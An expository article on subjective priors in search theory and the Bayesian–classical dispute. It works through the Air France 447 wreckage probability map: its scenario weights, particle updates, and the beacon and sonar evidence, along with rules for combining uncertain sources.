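# Subjective priors in real-world search problems and the dispute between Bayesian and classical statistics

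## Search problems, priors and the two schools of statistics

Search theory is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with finding an object of uncertain position when ships, sensors and time are limited. Practitioners use it to plan searches for wrecks, submarines and people adrift at sea. It is also part of a long argument among statisticians, because a search plan seems to need probabilities that express what somebody believes about a single event, and many statisticians would rather avoid these.

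Suppose an airliner has vanished over the ocean. Nobody has seen debris, and one ship with a sonar is standing by. The search director must tell the captain where to start tomorrow morning. More data would help, but the main way to get it is to search, and a day spent on one patch of sea can't be spent on another. Smaller emergencies pose the same problem. Gurley and Stone (2016) describe the search for John Aldridge, a lobster fisherman who disappeared from his boat in July 2013. He was on deck when his partner went below to sleep at about nine in the evening, and he was gone when the partner woke at six. The boat had run on autopilot all night, so Aldridge could have gone overboard anywhere along nine hours of track, and wind and current had been moving him ever since.

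Bayesian and classical statisticians disagree about what a searcher may rely on in choosing where to look. Bayesians hold that the searcher should start from numerical degrees of belief about where the object is, even when these rest partly on judgment. The classical tradition holds that decisions should rest on objective information, meaning measurements, counts and tested models that do not depend on who does the analysis.

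### The basic search equation

The analyst divides the search area into cells and gives each cell j a probability p(j) of holding the object. The probabilities sum to one, and together they make a probability map. A map that describes the state of knowledge before some piece of evidence comes in is a *prior*. The analyst also needs a *detection function*, d(j, z), which is the probability that z hours of effort in cell j would find the object if it is there. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, state the search problem in these terms. The probability of success is the sum, over all cells, of the two multiplied together:

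probability of success = p(1) × d(1, z₁) + p(2) × d(2, z₂) + … + p(J) × d(J, z_J)

The planner chooses the hours z₁, z₂ and so on to make this sum as large as possible without exceeding the hours available. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) calls p the probability of containment, d the probability of detection, and their product the probability of success. Success depends on both factors, since a very thorough search of the wrong cell has a high probability of detection but no chance of success.

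Detection functions usually show diminishing returns. The standard example is 1 − e^(−Wvt/A), which Frost and Stone (2001) call the random search formula in *Review of Search Theory*. W is the effective width of the strip the sensor covers, v is the searcher's speed, t is the time spent and A is the area of the cell. When the area swept equals the area of the cell, the formula gives 0.63 rather than 1, because some sweeps overlap and leave part of the cell unswept.

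Suppose the aircraft is in cell 1 with prior probability 0.6 and in cell 2 with prior probability 0.4. The ship searches cell 1 with a detection probability of 0.8 and finds nothing. The probability of this failure is 0.2 if the aircraft is in cell 1 and 1 if it is in cell 2. These two probabilities are the *likelihoods*. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*.

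| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Likelihood of the failed search | 0.20 | 1.00 | |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Posterior | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The probability for cell 2 has nearly doubled, although nobody has searched there. The U.S. Coast Guard text omits the rescaling and keeps the figures 0.12 and 0.40. Their sum, 0.52, is the share of the original probability that remains after the search. If the object is still missing when that share is very small, the planner has reason to suspect that the search is in the wrong place.

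If a second search would be as effective as the first, the ship should go to cell 2 tomorrow, but this depends on the prior. An analyst who had started with 0.9 for cell 1 would still give it a probability of 0.18/0.28 = 0.64 after the same failed search, and would send the ship back there. The choice changes at a prior of 5/6 for cell 1. Two competent analysts with the same sonar record can therefore send the ship to different cells. An analyst who gives a cell a prior of zero can never learn that the object is in it, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

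A searcher can divide effort between cells. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) adapts a two-cell example from Lawrence Stone's 1975 textbook. If the target is in a cell, searching there with effort z finds it with probability 1 − e^(−z). The best plan searches only the likelier cell until failure to find the target would make the two cells equally likely, then divides further effort equally. If cell 1 has a prior probability of 0.6, the division begins after 0.41 units of effort. Putting 1.61 units into cell 1 gives a detection probability of 0.8 if the target is there, and an overall probability of success of 0.48. Dividing the same effort optimally, with 1.01 units in cell 1 and 0.60 in cell 2, raises the probability of success to 0.56. Search theorists call this plan *uniformly optimal* because it gives the highest attainable probability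 of success at every moment, not only at the end.

### Two meanings of probability

Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, distinguishes two kinds of probability behind the figure of 0.56. Under the best plan, the searchers' chance of finding the aircraft is 0.63 if it is in cell 1 and 0.45 if it is in cell 2. The true detection probability is whichever of these applies, and it depends only on the sensor and on the effort spent where the aircraft really is. The searchers can calculate both values but do not know which applies. Their average, weighted by the prior, is 0.56, which Hong calls the subjective detection probability.

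Hong proved in an earlier paper that, under mild conditions, for any prior an analyst picks there is another whose uniformly optimal plan would have had a higher true detection probability at every moment. In the two-cell case, if the aircraft is in cell 1, giving that cell a prior probability of 0.7 would have worked better than 0.6, and 0.8 better still. Nobody can use the theorem to pick a prior, since that would require knowing where the aircraft is, but it does show that "optimal" in this field means optimal given the prior. Hong also showed that the true detection probability of a uniformly optimal plan approaches one as the search goes on. If the map covers the right area, then, a poor prior delays detection but does not prevent it, though the delay can be fatal for a person in cold water.

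An old distinction between probability as a frequency and probability as a degree of belief lies behind this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with a biased coin that lands heads 30% of the time and a person, Mary, who thinks the coin is fair. The chance of heads is 0.3, which is a fact about the coin, while Mary's subjective probability of heads is 0.5, which is a fact about Mary.

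Classical statisticians, also called frequentists, use only the first meaning. For them a probability describes how often something happens in a long run of repetitions, and they judge a method by how often it errs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains that a hypothesis cannot have a probability in this sense, because it is either true or false and has no tendency to occur. The detection function fits the classical definition, at least in principle, because engineers can tow a sonar past a test object many times and count the detections. But the wreck is in one place, so "it is in cell 1 with probability 0.6" does not describe a frequency. A classical statistician can say that a certain method of drawing search areas would enclose the true position in 95% of repetitions (such an area is a *confidence region*), but not that this particular area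 has a 95% probability of containing the wreck.

Bayesians use both kinds of probability in the same calculation. They assign probabilities to the location of a wreck just as they do to the next toss of a coin, since in both cases somebody is uncertain. The practical reason, according to Stone and colleagues, is that nobody can re-create a crash a thousand times and record where the aircraft hits the water. They also admit that the detection function is not always as objective as the textbook version, because searchers have often never tested their sensors against the kind of object they are looking for. When they haven't, both factors of the search equation depend on judgment.

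The dispute is much older than its application to searches for wrecks. Thomas Bayes's essay appeared in 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the idea into a general method from 1774 onwards. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave it its modern form around 1930, treating probability as degree of belief, while Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson were building classical statistics in the same decades. Classical statisticians have objected ever since that relying on personal belief is unscientific. Bayesians reply that every analysis has a subjective starting point and that a prior at least states it openly, whereas the convention of calling a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05 hides an arbitrary choice.

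### How the quarrel reached search theory

Search theory began in 1942 in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, in response to German submarines in the Atlantic. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined in 1943 and, with a few colleagues, turned scattered results into a theory. His report *Search and Screening* (1946) was secret at first. Its theoretical content was later published in three articles under the title *The Theory of Search*, the last of them Koopman (1957). According to Frost and Stone, Koopman set out the elements that planners still use: a prior over locations, a detection function, a limit on effort, and the aim of maximizing the probability of success. His best-known solution is for an object whose possible positions follow a bell-shaped distribution around a navigational fix. In this solution, the searcher puts the most effort into the centre, less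 further out, and none beyond a radius that grows with the effort available.

A classical statistician need not object much to the prior in that problem, because navigators take many fixes and a navy can measure how far off they tend to be. A vessel that sinks for unknown reasons at an unknown point of its voyage is a harder case. Stone met one in 1968, when he spent seven weeks at sea advising the search for the submarine *Scorpion*. The research that followed led to *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975), which extended Koopman's results and won the Lanchester Prize for operations research. In *Search Theory* (2017), a profile from INFORMS, the field's professional society, Stone recalled that Koopman objected to subjective probabilities, while he himself thought the theory was hard to apply without them.

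In *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* (1979), Koopman required objective evidence for every numerical probability in a study of the outside world. He saw no conflict between this requirement and a subjective conception of what probability means. Someone can accept that a probability of 0.6 expresses a degree of belief and still want to know what measurement supports that number.

### Where a prior comes from

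The most obvious source of a prior is past frequencies. If searchers have records of many similar losses, they can tally how far each object was found from its last known position. But they have to decide which losses are similar. For a missing airliner, they could include all airliner losses or only those in which the aircraft lost control at cruising height. A narrower class fits the case better but has fewer members. The narrowest contains only the missing aircraft, so any frequency in it must be zero or one. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem.

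A prior can also come from a formal rule. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no known reason to prefer one of them. The principle of maximum entropy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) presents as its generalization, selects the least informative distribution. Such rules are attractive because two analysts who apply them in the same way get the same answer, provided they also describe the problem in the same way. Suppose the aircraft came down somewhere within a circle around its last known position. Two analysts could both claim to favour no alternative and still disagree. One who spreads the probability evenly over the area puts a quarter of it within half the radius, while one who treats every distance from the centre as equally probable puts half of it there.

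The remaining source is a person's judgment. A pilot, an oceanographer or an accident investigator considers what probably happened and puts numbers on it, often with the help of a structured interview procedure called *elicitation*. Only the rules of probability and the person's good sense constrain these numbers. In practice, analysts mix these sources. The prior for Air France 447 combined an even spread over a circle, the record of nine earlier accidents, and weights that the analysts chose by judgment.

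### What "unavoidable" could mean

Bayesians often say that subjective priors are unavoidable in a search of this kind. "Unavoidable" can refer to three different claims here, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim about priors is that anyone who follows a sensible search plan acts as if they had one. Suppose a captain searches cell 1 with a detection probability of 0.8, fails, and immediately searches it again with equal effectiveness. If he wants the best chance of success, he is acting like someone whose prior for cell 1 was above 5/6, even if he has never thought of a number. Defenders of this claim about the logic of choice support it with coherence arguments, which are proofs that people whose choices fit no set of probabilities can be led into certain loss. If the claim is right, it holds for every search, with any amount of data. It does not imply that the captain's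 implicit prior is a good one, or that he would do better to write it down.

A different claim is that sparse data do not determine the prior, so judgment has to supply it. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, maintained that nine earlier accidents could not have produced a usable map without subjective probabilities. The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, thought that using those accidents made it hard to call the loss unique. The INFORMS profile goes further than Stone and suggests that a lack of data for frequentist inference is practically the definition of a search problem. That seems too strong, because it fits the search for a wreck in deep water far better than the daily searches of a coast guard that keeps records.

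The last claim is that searchers should state their judgments as numbers and carry them through the calculation to the final map. The usual alternative is for experienced people to discuss the evidence and agree on a box to search. Stone holds that the great advantage of Bayesian analysis is that it carries judgments and uncertainties through to the map correctly, and that classical statistics has no framework for doing so. Welsh accepts this advantage but points out that the calculation carries only the uncertainties that the analysts decided to include. Unlike the logic of choice, the claim about method can be tested by comparing searches planned with and without explicit probabilities. The arithmetic of the update is the same whether or not people's probabilities are accurate, but one can also check their *calibration*, that is, whether events to which they give a probability of 0.7 happen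 about 70% of the time.

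## How the Air France 447 probability map was calculated

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, disappeared over the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009. It was more than 500 nautical miles from the nearest coast, in airspace without radar coverage. The aircraft transmitted its GPS position every ten minutes, and its last reported position, sent at 02:10:34, was 2.98°N, 30.59°W. It also sent maintenance messages, which stopped at 02:14:26, although another should have followed within a minute.

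France's air accident investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), inferred that the aircraft had hit the water within five minutes of its last known position. At cruising speed it could have covered 40 nautical miles (74 km) in that time, so the wreck had to lie within a circle of that radius. The circle covers about 17,000 km² of sea, where the seabed is partly mountainous and about 3,000 metres deep on average.

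Aircraft and ships searched the surface for more than five days before they found any debris, which by then lay 38 nautical miles north of the last known position. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) describes the three underwater searches that followed, none of which found the wreck. From 10 June to 10 July 2009, two tugs towed US Navy hydrophones (underwater microphones) near the seabed to listen for the locator beacons on the two flight recorders. The beacons' batteries would last about 40 days. In August a French research ship towed a side-looking sonar, which forms an image of the seabed from echoes, over 1,230 km² south of the last known position. In April and May 2010 two ships covered nearly 6,300 km² by sonar, mostly to the north and west, at a cost of €12 million.

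### The oceanographers' rectangle

The 2010 search started in a rectangle that a group of oceanographers had recommended. They used reverse drift, a method that takes the place and time at which somebody saw a floating body or piece of debris and traces its movement back to the time of the crash, using estimates of current and wind. Several agencies had tried this in June 2009, but their answers differed by about 100 km, more than the radius of the circle. BEA therefore convened a larger group late in 2009 and gave it about three months. *Estimating the wreckage location of the Rio-Paris af447* (Ollitrault, Blanke and colleagues, 2010) presents the group's work.

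The group estimated the currents both by interpolating between the tracks of drifting buoys, including 17 that belonged to fisheries, and by running numerical models of the ocean. The oceanographers picked six sightings of bodies and debris, traced them backward through each set of currents, and averaged the resulting crash positions. According to Stone and colleagues, the group removed trajectories it considered outliers, gave each remaining estimate a bell-shaped error in two dimensions, and combined the estimates into a weighted mean with its own error. It then drew a rectangle around that mean to contain the wreck with 95% probability. The rectangle covered about 3,000 km² north and west of the last known position.

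BEA took the 95% as the probability that the wreck lay in the zone, which is not what it means in classical statistics. Under either interpretation, the figure is only as reliable as the error estimates used to calculate it, and these were too small. Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues report in *Search of the AF447 wreckage area* that the numerical models misplaced a drifting object by 35 to 100 km after five days. On 1 and 2 June, the nearest surface buoys were at least 100 km from the last known position. Averaging several estimates cancels independent errors, but the lack of measurements of the current near the crash affected every estimate, so averaging could not cancel the error it caused.

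Some members of the group, Drévillon, Greiner and colleagues (2012), later explained in *A strategy for producing refined currents in the Equatorial Atlantic* why they had proposed such a small area. The group had outlined the spread of the average positions. An outline of all the probable positions would have been much larger and would have included the wreck. The group knew that the small zone was probably more precise than its method could justify, but earlier searches had covered the sea near the last known position with some confidence, and the searchers needed somewhere to start. A judgment about the beacon search therefore helped to shape the rectangle, although the calculation did not include that judgment as a number.

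### Three scenarios and their weights

In July 2010 BEA asked Metron, the American firm where Stone is chief scientist, to review the evidence and produce a probability map. The team built its prior from three scenarios, each a self-consistent account of the loss with its own distribution over locations. It removed any probability outside the 40-nautical-mile circle and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Later evidence could therefore not have moved any probability outside the circle, even if BEA's limit had been wrong.

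The first scenario is uniform, so equal areas of the circle have equal probability. It represents ignorance of what the aircraft did after its last position report.

The second uses nine past accidents, studied by BEA and its Russian counterpart, in which a commercial aircraft lost control at cruising altitude. When the distances were adjusted to Flight 447's altitude of 35,000 feet, all nine aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of the point where the emergency began. The team represented this record by a circular normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in two dimensions with no preferred direction. It centred the curve on the last known position, as if the emergency had begun there, and gave it a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles along each axis. This puts half the probability within 9.4 nautical miles of the centre and 96% within 20.

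For the third scenario, the team did its own reverse-drift calculation, using the oceanographers' current estimates and a US Navy wind model. It had no good model of how wind moves debris, so it used only the bodies that ships had recovered between 6 and 10 June. Its formula for bodies came from experiments with a floating manikin. In a wind of W metres per second, a body drifts downwind at an average of 1.17W + 10.2 centimetres per second, in addition to its movement with the current. A wind of 10 metres per second therefore adds about 19 km a day.

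The team marked out the areas where ships had recovered bodies on each day and drew 16,000 random starting positions from each area. It traced each position back in time in one-hour steps, adding random errors to the current (standard deviation 0.22 knots) and the wind (2.0 knots). The resulting crash positions spread far beyond the circle, so this scenario did little to narrow the search.

The prior was a weighted mixture of the three distributions:

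P = 0.35 × D₁ + 0.35 × D₂ + 0.30 × D₃

Here D₁ is the uniform scenario, D₂ the accident scenario and D₃ the reverse-drift scenario. Each weight is a subjective probability that the scenario represents what happened. The team chose the weights after discussions with BEA's analysts, and gave reverse drift the lowest because of the doubts about the currents. (It later thought that it should have treated the drift evidence as a likelihood instead.)

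The accident scenario has a strong effect near the centre. Its probability density is nine times that of the uniform scenario at 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position, where the wreck was found. The area within 20 nautical miles of that position is a quarter of the full circle, but the first two scenarios alone give it a probability of 0.42.

### The particle method

To make the mixture easy to update, the team represented it with 75,000 random draws, called particles. Each particle is a possible position of the wreck and starts with a weight of 1/75,000, so regions of high prior probability contain many particles. The probability of a map cell is the sum of its particles' weights. The team computed the map with a modified version of SAROPS, the US Coast Guard's search-planning program.

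A failed search changes the weights and leaves the particles where they are. For each particle n, the team estimated p_d(n), the probability that the search would have detected the wreck if it lay there. Bayes' rule then gives

new weight of n = (1 − p_d(n)) × old weight of n / S

where S is the sum of (1 − p_d) × old weight over all particles. This is the two-cell calculation from the previous section with 75,000 positions in place of two, and 1 − p_d(n) is the likelihood of the failed search.

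The team applied the rule four times, once for each failed search, and used each posterior as the prior for the next step.

### Updating for the surface search

Each particle marks a position on the seabed. The team assumed that the wreckage had sunk straight down, so the same position was also a possible point of impact. From there the program simulated six days of drift for a piece of debris and calculated how close each search aircraft had flown to it. The debris that searchers found on 6 June included a large part of a galley, roughly the size of a four-man raft. The Coast Guard has tables of the probability of spotting such a raft from the air, based on distance, altitude, speed, visibility and sea state. Multiplying the probabilities of failure for all the flight legs gave q(n), the probability that the whole search would have missed debris from particle n.

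The team did not trust these figures on their own. Under its assumptions, aircraft should probably have spotted something in less than six days, so perhaps the search had been ineffective for reasons that nobody knew. It judged the probability of this to be 0.7 and set

1 − p_d(n) = 0.7 + 0.3 × q(n)

A particle keeps 0.7 of its weight before rescaling even if the search aircraft would certainly have spotted its debris, so the discount limits how far this search could change the map.

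In *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (2011), Stone, Keller and colleagues describe the step differently. They first updated the prior as if the surface search had been effective. They then gave the result a weight of 0.3 and mixed it with the uniform and accident scenarios, which had a combined weight of 0.7. Leaving aside the effect of the search, this lowers the weight of the reverse-drift scenario from 0.30 to 0.09 and raises the accident scenario's weight from 0.35 to 0.455. The two procedures would generally produce different maps, and the 2011 procedure puts more probability near the centre.

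### Updating for the beacon search

The beacon search had the largest effect of the three underwater searches. The team used the loudness of the beacons and the loss of sound in water to estimate that a hydrophone had a probability of at least 0.9 of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres to either side. It used 0.9, the low end of that range, because estimates based on manufacturers' specifications tend to be optimistic.

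The crash might also have destroyed the beacons. The team put the probability that a single beacon survived at 0.8. If the two survived or failed independently, the probability of detecting at least one was

0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92

The first term covers the case of two working beacons and the second the case of one. If the beacons always survived or failed together, the team put the probability at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. (This counts two working beacons as one. With a separate chance of hearing each, the figure would be 0.79.) Nobody knew how closely the fates of the two beacons were linked, so the team gave a weight of 0.25 to independence and 0.75 to complete dependence:

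0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.77

The program multiplied the weight of every particle within 1,730 metres of a tow line by 0.23, then rescaled the weights. In the 2011 account, Stone and colleagues also halved the detection probability to 0.385 for the last ten days of the search, when the beacons had passed their certified life of 30 days.

The published accounts disagree about where the survival figure of 0.8 came from. The later paper attributes it to data from previous crashes, whereas the 2011 account calls it an assumption the team made after looking at the condition of the recovered wreckage and conferring with BEA. Stone wrote in *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011) that data from past crashes showed the beacons to be highly reliable, with a very low probability that both would fail, but that the team allowed for failure "in spite of this evidence". The team therefore seems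 to have chosen 0.8 by judgment, overriding the failure rate in the crash data.

### Updating for the two sonar searches

For the sonar search of August 2009, the team used a detection probability of 0.9 inside the area covered and zero elsewhere. The team considered this subjective estimate conservative, and the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums. The team also used 0.9 for the search of April and May 2010. According to the 2011 account, it lowered the figure to 0.5 or 0.1 on some patches of difficult terrain.

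That account also gives the cumulative probability of detection, which is the chance, given the prior, that the underwater searches up to a certain point would have found the wreck. It was 0.41 after the beacon search, 0.45 after the first sonar search and 0.58 after the second. Given these figures, the failure of all three searches was not very surprising and was no reason to abandon the map.

### The second map and the discovery

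The first map allowed for a 0.16 probability, implied by the team's own figures, that both beacons had failed. Because the team still had doubts about the beacons, it also issued a second map that left out the beacon search, as if both had certainly failed. It later said that a joint distribution over beacon failure and wreck location would have been better than two maps. Assuming that both beacons failed lowers the cumulative probability of detection from 0.58 to 0.29. By contrast, if the probability that the oceanographers' rectangle held the wreck had really been 0.95, a sonar search of it with a detection probability of 0.9 would have had a 0.86 chance of success.

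BEA published Metron's study on 20 January 2011. BEA decided to start the next search at the centre of the circle and skip areas that sonar had already covered. According to BEA, this strategy came from a review of the earlier searches, and Metron's findings reinforced it. Three underwater robots began work on 25 March. On 2 April analysts found a cluster of sonar echoes in the data from the 18th mission, and photographs confirmed the next day that it was the aircraft. The wreck lay 6.5 nautical miles north-north-east of the last known position, at a depth of 3,900 metres.

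On the second map, this position falls in an area of high probability. On the first, it falls in the strip that the hydrophones had covered, where the program had multiplied the weights by 0.23. The centre of the first map still had a fairly high probability because its prior density was much higher than that of the outer areas. In a rough calculation with only the uniform and accident scenarios, the prior density at the wreck's position was about ten times the density at a point 30 nautical miles out. After the beacon search, it was still 2.3 times the density at an unsearched point at that distance.

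This ranking depended on numbers that the team set by judgment. If the team had been certain that the beacons survived, the factor would have been 0.1 or less, and the wreck's position would at best have ranked equal to the unsearched point. The unsearched point would have ranked higher if the team had instead lowered the weight of the accident scenario from 0.35 to below about 0.19 and added the difference to the uniform scenario.

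Nobody heard the beacons probably because they had failed, but neither the success of the second map nor a later test of one beacon proved this. BEA reconstructed the tow lines and found that a hydrophone had come within about 2,350 metres of the voice recorder's beacon on 22 June 2009 and 2,000 metres on 23 June. The hydrophone was about 1,700 metres above the seabed, so the horizontal distances were roughly 1,600 and 1,100 metres, both within the range that Metron had assumed. When a salvage ship raised the two recorders in May 2011, only the voice recorder still had its beacon. Stone and colleagues report that this beacon gave no signal when connected to a fully charged battery, and they conclude that the crash had damaged it. BEA found that the signal was abnormal even with a new battery, but called the test inconclusive because, after two years, nobody could tell what state the beacon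 had been in just after the crash. The hydrophone operators had not recorded the raw sound, so analysts could not check it later for a faint signal.

### The claim of a lost year

Stone and colleagues claim that the failure to use a Bayesian approach in planning the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to one year. In a later talk, *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (2017), Stone blamed the delay on the oceanographers' recommendation, which he said rested on ad hoc methods. The dates are consistent with the claimed delay, since the 2010 search began on 2 April and searchers identified the wreck on 3 April 2011. Much of the evidence was also available before the 2010 search. The Russian investigators had presented their accident study in October 2009, and the circle and the record of the beacon search were older.

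The claim nevertheless concerns a search that never took place, and it holds only if analysts in early 2010, before sonar had ruled out much of the north and west, would have chosen numbers that kept the centre among the most probable areas on the map. The oceanographers also came to favour the centre without a map like Metron's. In November 2010, two months before BEA published Metron's study, Ollitrault concluded from the failed sonar search and a simple model of the currents that the circle of 20 nautical miles around the last known position was a potential target. Because this conclusion came after the 2010 search, it doesn't refute the claim that a year was lost, but it makes the 2011 success weak evidence that only a Bayesian calculation could have led searchers to the right place.

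### Where each number came from

The table sorts the inputs by their main basis. If an input has a second basis, it is usually a judgment about how to apply a measurement or a past record to this case. Some inputs, including the scenario weights and the discount on the surface search, are based on judgment alone.

| Input | Value or form | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Last known position | 2.98°N, 30.59°W | Measurement |
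| Limit on distance flown | 40 nautical miles | Measurement (message times) and physical model (speed × time) |
| Uniform scenario | Equal probability per unit of area | Judgment |
| Accident scenario | Nine accidents, all within 20 nautical miles | Frequency from past cases |
| Shape of the accident scenario | Circular normal, standard deviation 8 nautical miles | Judgment, fitted to the nine cases |
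| Positions and times of recovered bodies | 6–10 June 2009 | Measurement |
| Currents and winds | Gridded estimates with random errors | Physical model |
| Drift of a body in the wind | 1.17W + 10.2 cm/s downwind | Measurement (manikin experiments) |
| Scenario weights | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | Judgment |
| Path of the wreckage to the seabed | Straight down | Judgment |
| Tracks of search aircraft and ships, areas covered by sonar | Search records | Measurement |
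| Chance of spotting floating debris | Coast Guard tables for a four-man raft | Frequency from past cases, with judgment that a galley is similar |
| Chance that the surface search was ineffective | 0.7 | Judgment |
| Chance of hearing a working beacon | 0.9 within 1,730 metres | Physical model, capped by judgment |
| Chance that a beacon survived | 0.8 | Judgment, though one account cites past cases |
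| Weights for independent and linked beacon survival | 0.25, 0.75 | Judgment |
| Detection probability after day 30 (2011 account) | 0.385 | Judgment |
| Chance that sonar detects the wreck | 0.9, lower on difficult terrain | Judgment, supported by small objects detected |

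## Rules for combining uncertain quantities into one posterior

The Air France team averaged its three scenarios and then multiplied the result by the likelihood of each failed search. Averaging and multiplying rest on different assumptions about how pieces of information are related, and the choice between them can change where a ship searches.

Suppose a wreck lies in one of three cells. One source gives the cells probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Averaging them gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which puts the middle cell only slightly ahead. Multiplying them cell by cell and rescaling gives 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19. The middle cell is now well ahead because it is the only one to which neither source gives a low probability.

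### Rival stories and independent evidence

Averaging is correct when the sources assume different scenarios and only one can be true. One distribution might assume that the pilots turned back and the other that they flew on. Both give the middle cell a probability of 0.4, so its probability is 0.4 whichever scenario is true, and the agreement between them does not raise it.

Multiplying is correct when the sources, such as a sonar echo and an oil slick, are independent evidence about a single story. Because one location must account for both, a cell that fits each moderately well can have a higher probability than cells that fit one well and the other badly. "Independent" means that, for any given location, the error in one source doesn't help predict the error in the other. The analyst multiplies the likelihoods and counts the prior once. If two maps started from the same prior, their product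 counts it twice, so the analyst has to divide by that prior. With a uniform prior, as in the three-cell example, the division has no effect.

Shared data cause the same problem as a shared prior. Suppose two teams run drift models on the same estimates of the current, and both arrive at probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying their maps gives 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, which makes the analyst more certain without any new information. Averaging leaves the numbers unchanged. It is safer when nobody knows how much two sources share, although it ignores real corroboration when they share nothing.

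This distinction explains why Stone and colleagues came to think that they had used the drift evidence wrongly. An aircraft that lost control near its last known position would also have left bodies drifting on the surface, so the drift calculation is not an alternative to the accident record. They had included it as one of three scenarios, with a weight of 0.30, so it did not affect the other 0.70 of the prior, whereas a likelihood would have reweighted the whole map. They wrote that they should have averaged the uniform and accident scenarios and multiplied the result by the drift distribution. In his 2017 talk, Stone also gave up running the drift backwards. He preferred to start simulated debris in each cell, run it forward, and find the probability that it reaches the place where searchers found the real debris, which is by definition the likelihood.

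It is less clear that multiplying would have been wise in 2010. In his reply to Welsh, Stone said that in hindsight the drift distribution, cut off at the circle, would have been a fairly good prior by itself, but he also had little confidence in it. When sources are multiplied, a bad drift model can rule out a cell that every other source favours. A mixture preserves the probability that the other scenarios contribute to that cell. An analyst who multiplies can get similar protection by including doubt in the likelihood, as the team did when it allowed a 0.7 chance that the surface search had been ineffective.

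The team also used the same current estimates twice, once to trace bodies backward and once to simulate how far debris would have drifted during the surface search. Multiplying the two results treats one error in the current estimates as two separate errors. In the mixture, this double counting affected only the drift scenario's share of the map.

### How a failed search changes the scenario weights

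A failed search is evidence about the scenarios as well as about the cells. Each scenario i implies its own probability of failure, F(i), which is the sum over all cells of the scenario's probability for the cell times the probability of missing the wreck there. Bayes' rule then gives

new weight of scenario i = w(i) × F(i) / [w(1) × F(1) + w(2) × F(2) + …]

A simplified prior for Air France 447 could use only the uniform and accident scenarios, with equal weights. The accident scenario puts 0.96 of its probability within 20 nautical miles of the last known position, and the uniform scenario puts 0.25 there. A search of that whole area with a detection probability of 0.77 would fail with probability 0.26 under the accident scenario and 0.81 under the uniform one. Its failure would therefore cut the weight of the accident scenario from 0.50 to 0.25.

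The particle method updates the scenario weights without a separate step, because each particle belongs to one scenario and the sum of a scenario's particle weights is its new weight. It is a mistake to update each scenario's map separately and then recombine the maps with the old weights. In the imagined search, this would give the inner circle a probability of 0.45 instead of the correct 0.26, because the analysts would trust the accident scenario as much as before, even though the search had made it much less likely.

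### Location and beacon state together

The same reasoning applies to any unknown that affects whether a search succeeds. When the hydrophones detected nothing from Flight 447, they may have been in the wrong place, the beacons may have been dead, or the hydrophones may have missed a working beacon nearby. A joint distribution covers these possibilities by giving a probability to each combination of location and beacon state.

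Suppose the wreck is in zone A with probability 0.5, and the beacons are dead with probability 0.2 wherever it lies. Hydrophones search zone A and detect nothing, though they would detect working beacons there with probability 0.9. Sonar ships then search everywhere else with a detection probability of 0.9 and also find nothing.

| | A, beacons working | A, beacons dead | Elsewhere, beacons working | Elsewhere, beacons dead | Total for A | Total for dead beacons |
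|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of silence | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| After the silence | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Likelihood of the failed sonar search | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| After the sonar search | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The ships should search elsewhere after detecting no beacon signal, then return to zone A if the sonar search fails. Although the sonar search does not test the beacons, its failure raises the probability that they are dead from 0.31 to 0.58. This is because the failure makes it more likely that the wreck is in zone A, and a wreck there probably has dead beacons.

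A planner who needs only a map of locations adds the probabilities of the beacon states at each location, which gives 0.21 + 0.53 = 0.74 for zone A. Statisticians call this summing out, or marginalizing over, the beacon state. Adding the dead-beacon probabilities across all locations gives the total probability that the beacons are dead.

The alternative is to issue one map for working beacons and another for dead ones, as Metron did. After the sonar search, zone A has a probability of 0.50 on the first map and 0.91 on the second, and the search director has to decide how far to trust each. If the director keeps the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2, zone A's combined probability is 0.58. But the two failed searches have changed the weights to 0.42 and 0.58, which give a combined probability of 0.74. Stone told Welsh that a joint distribution would have given BEA a numerical estimate of the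 chance that the beacons had failed.

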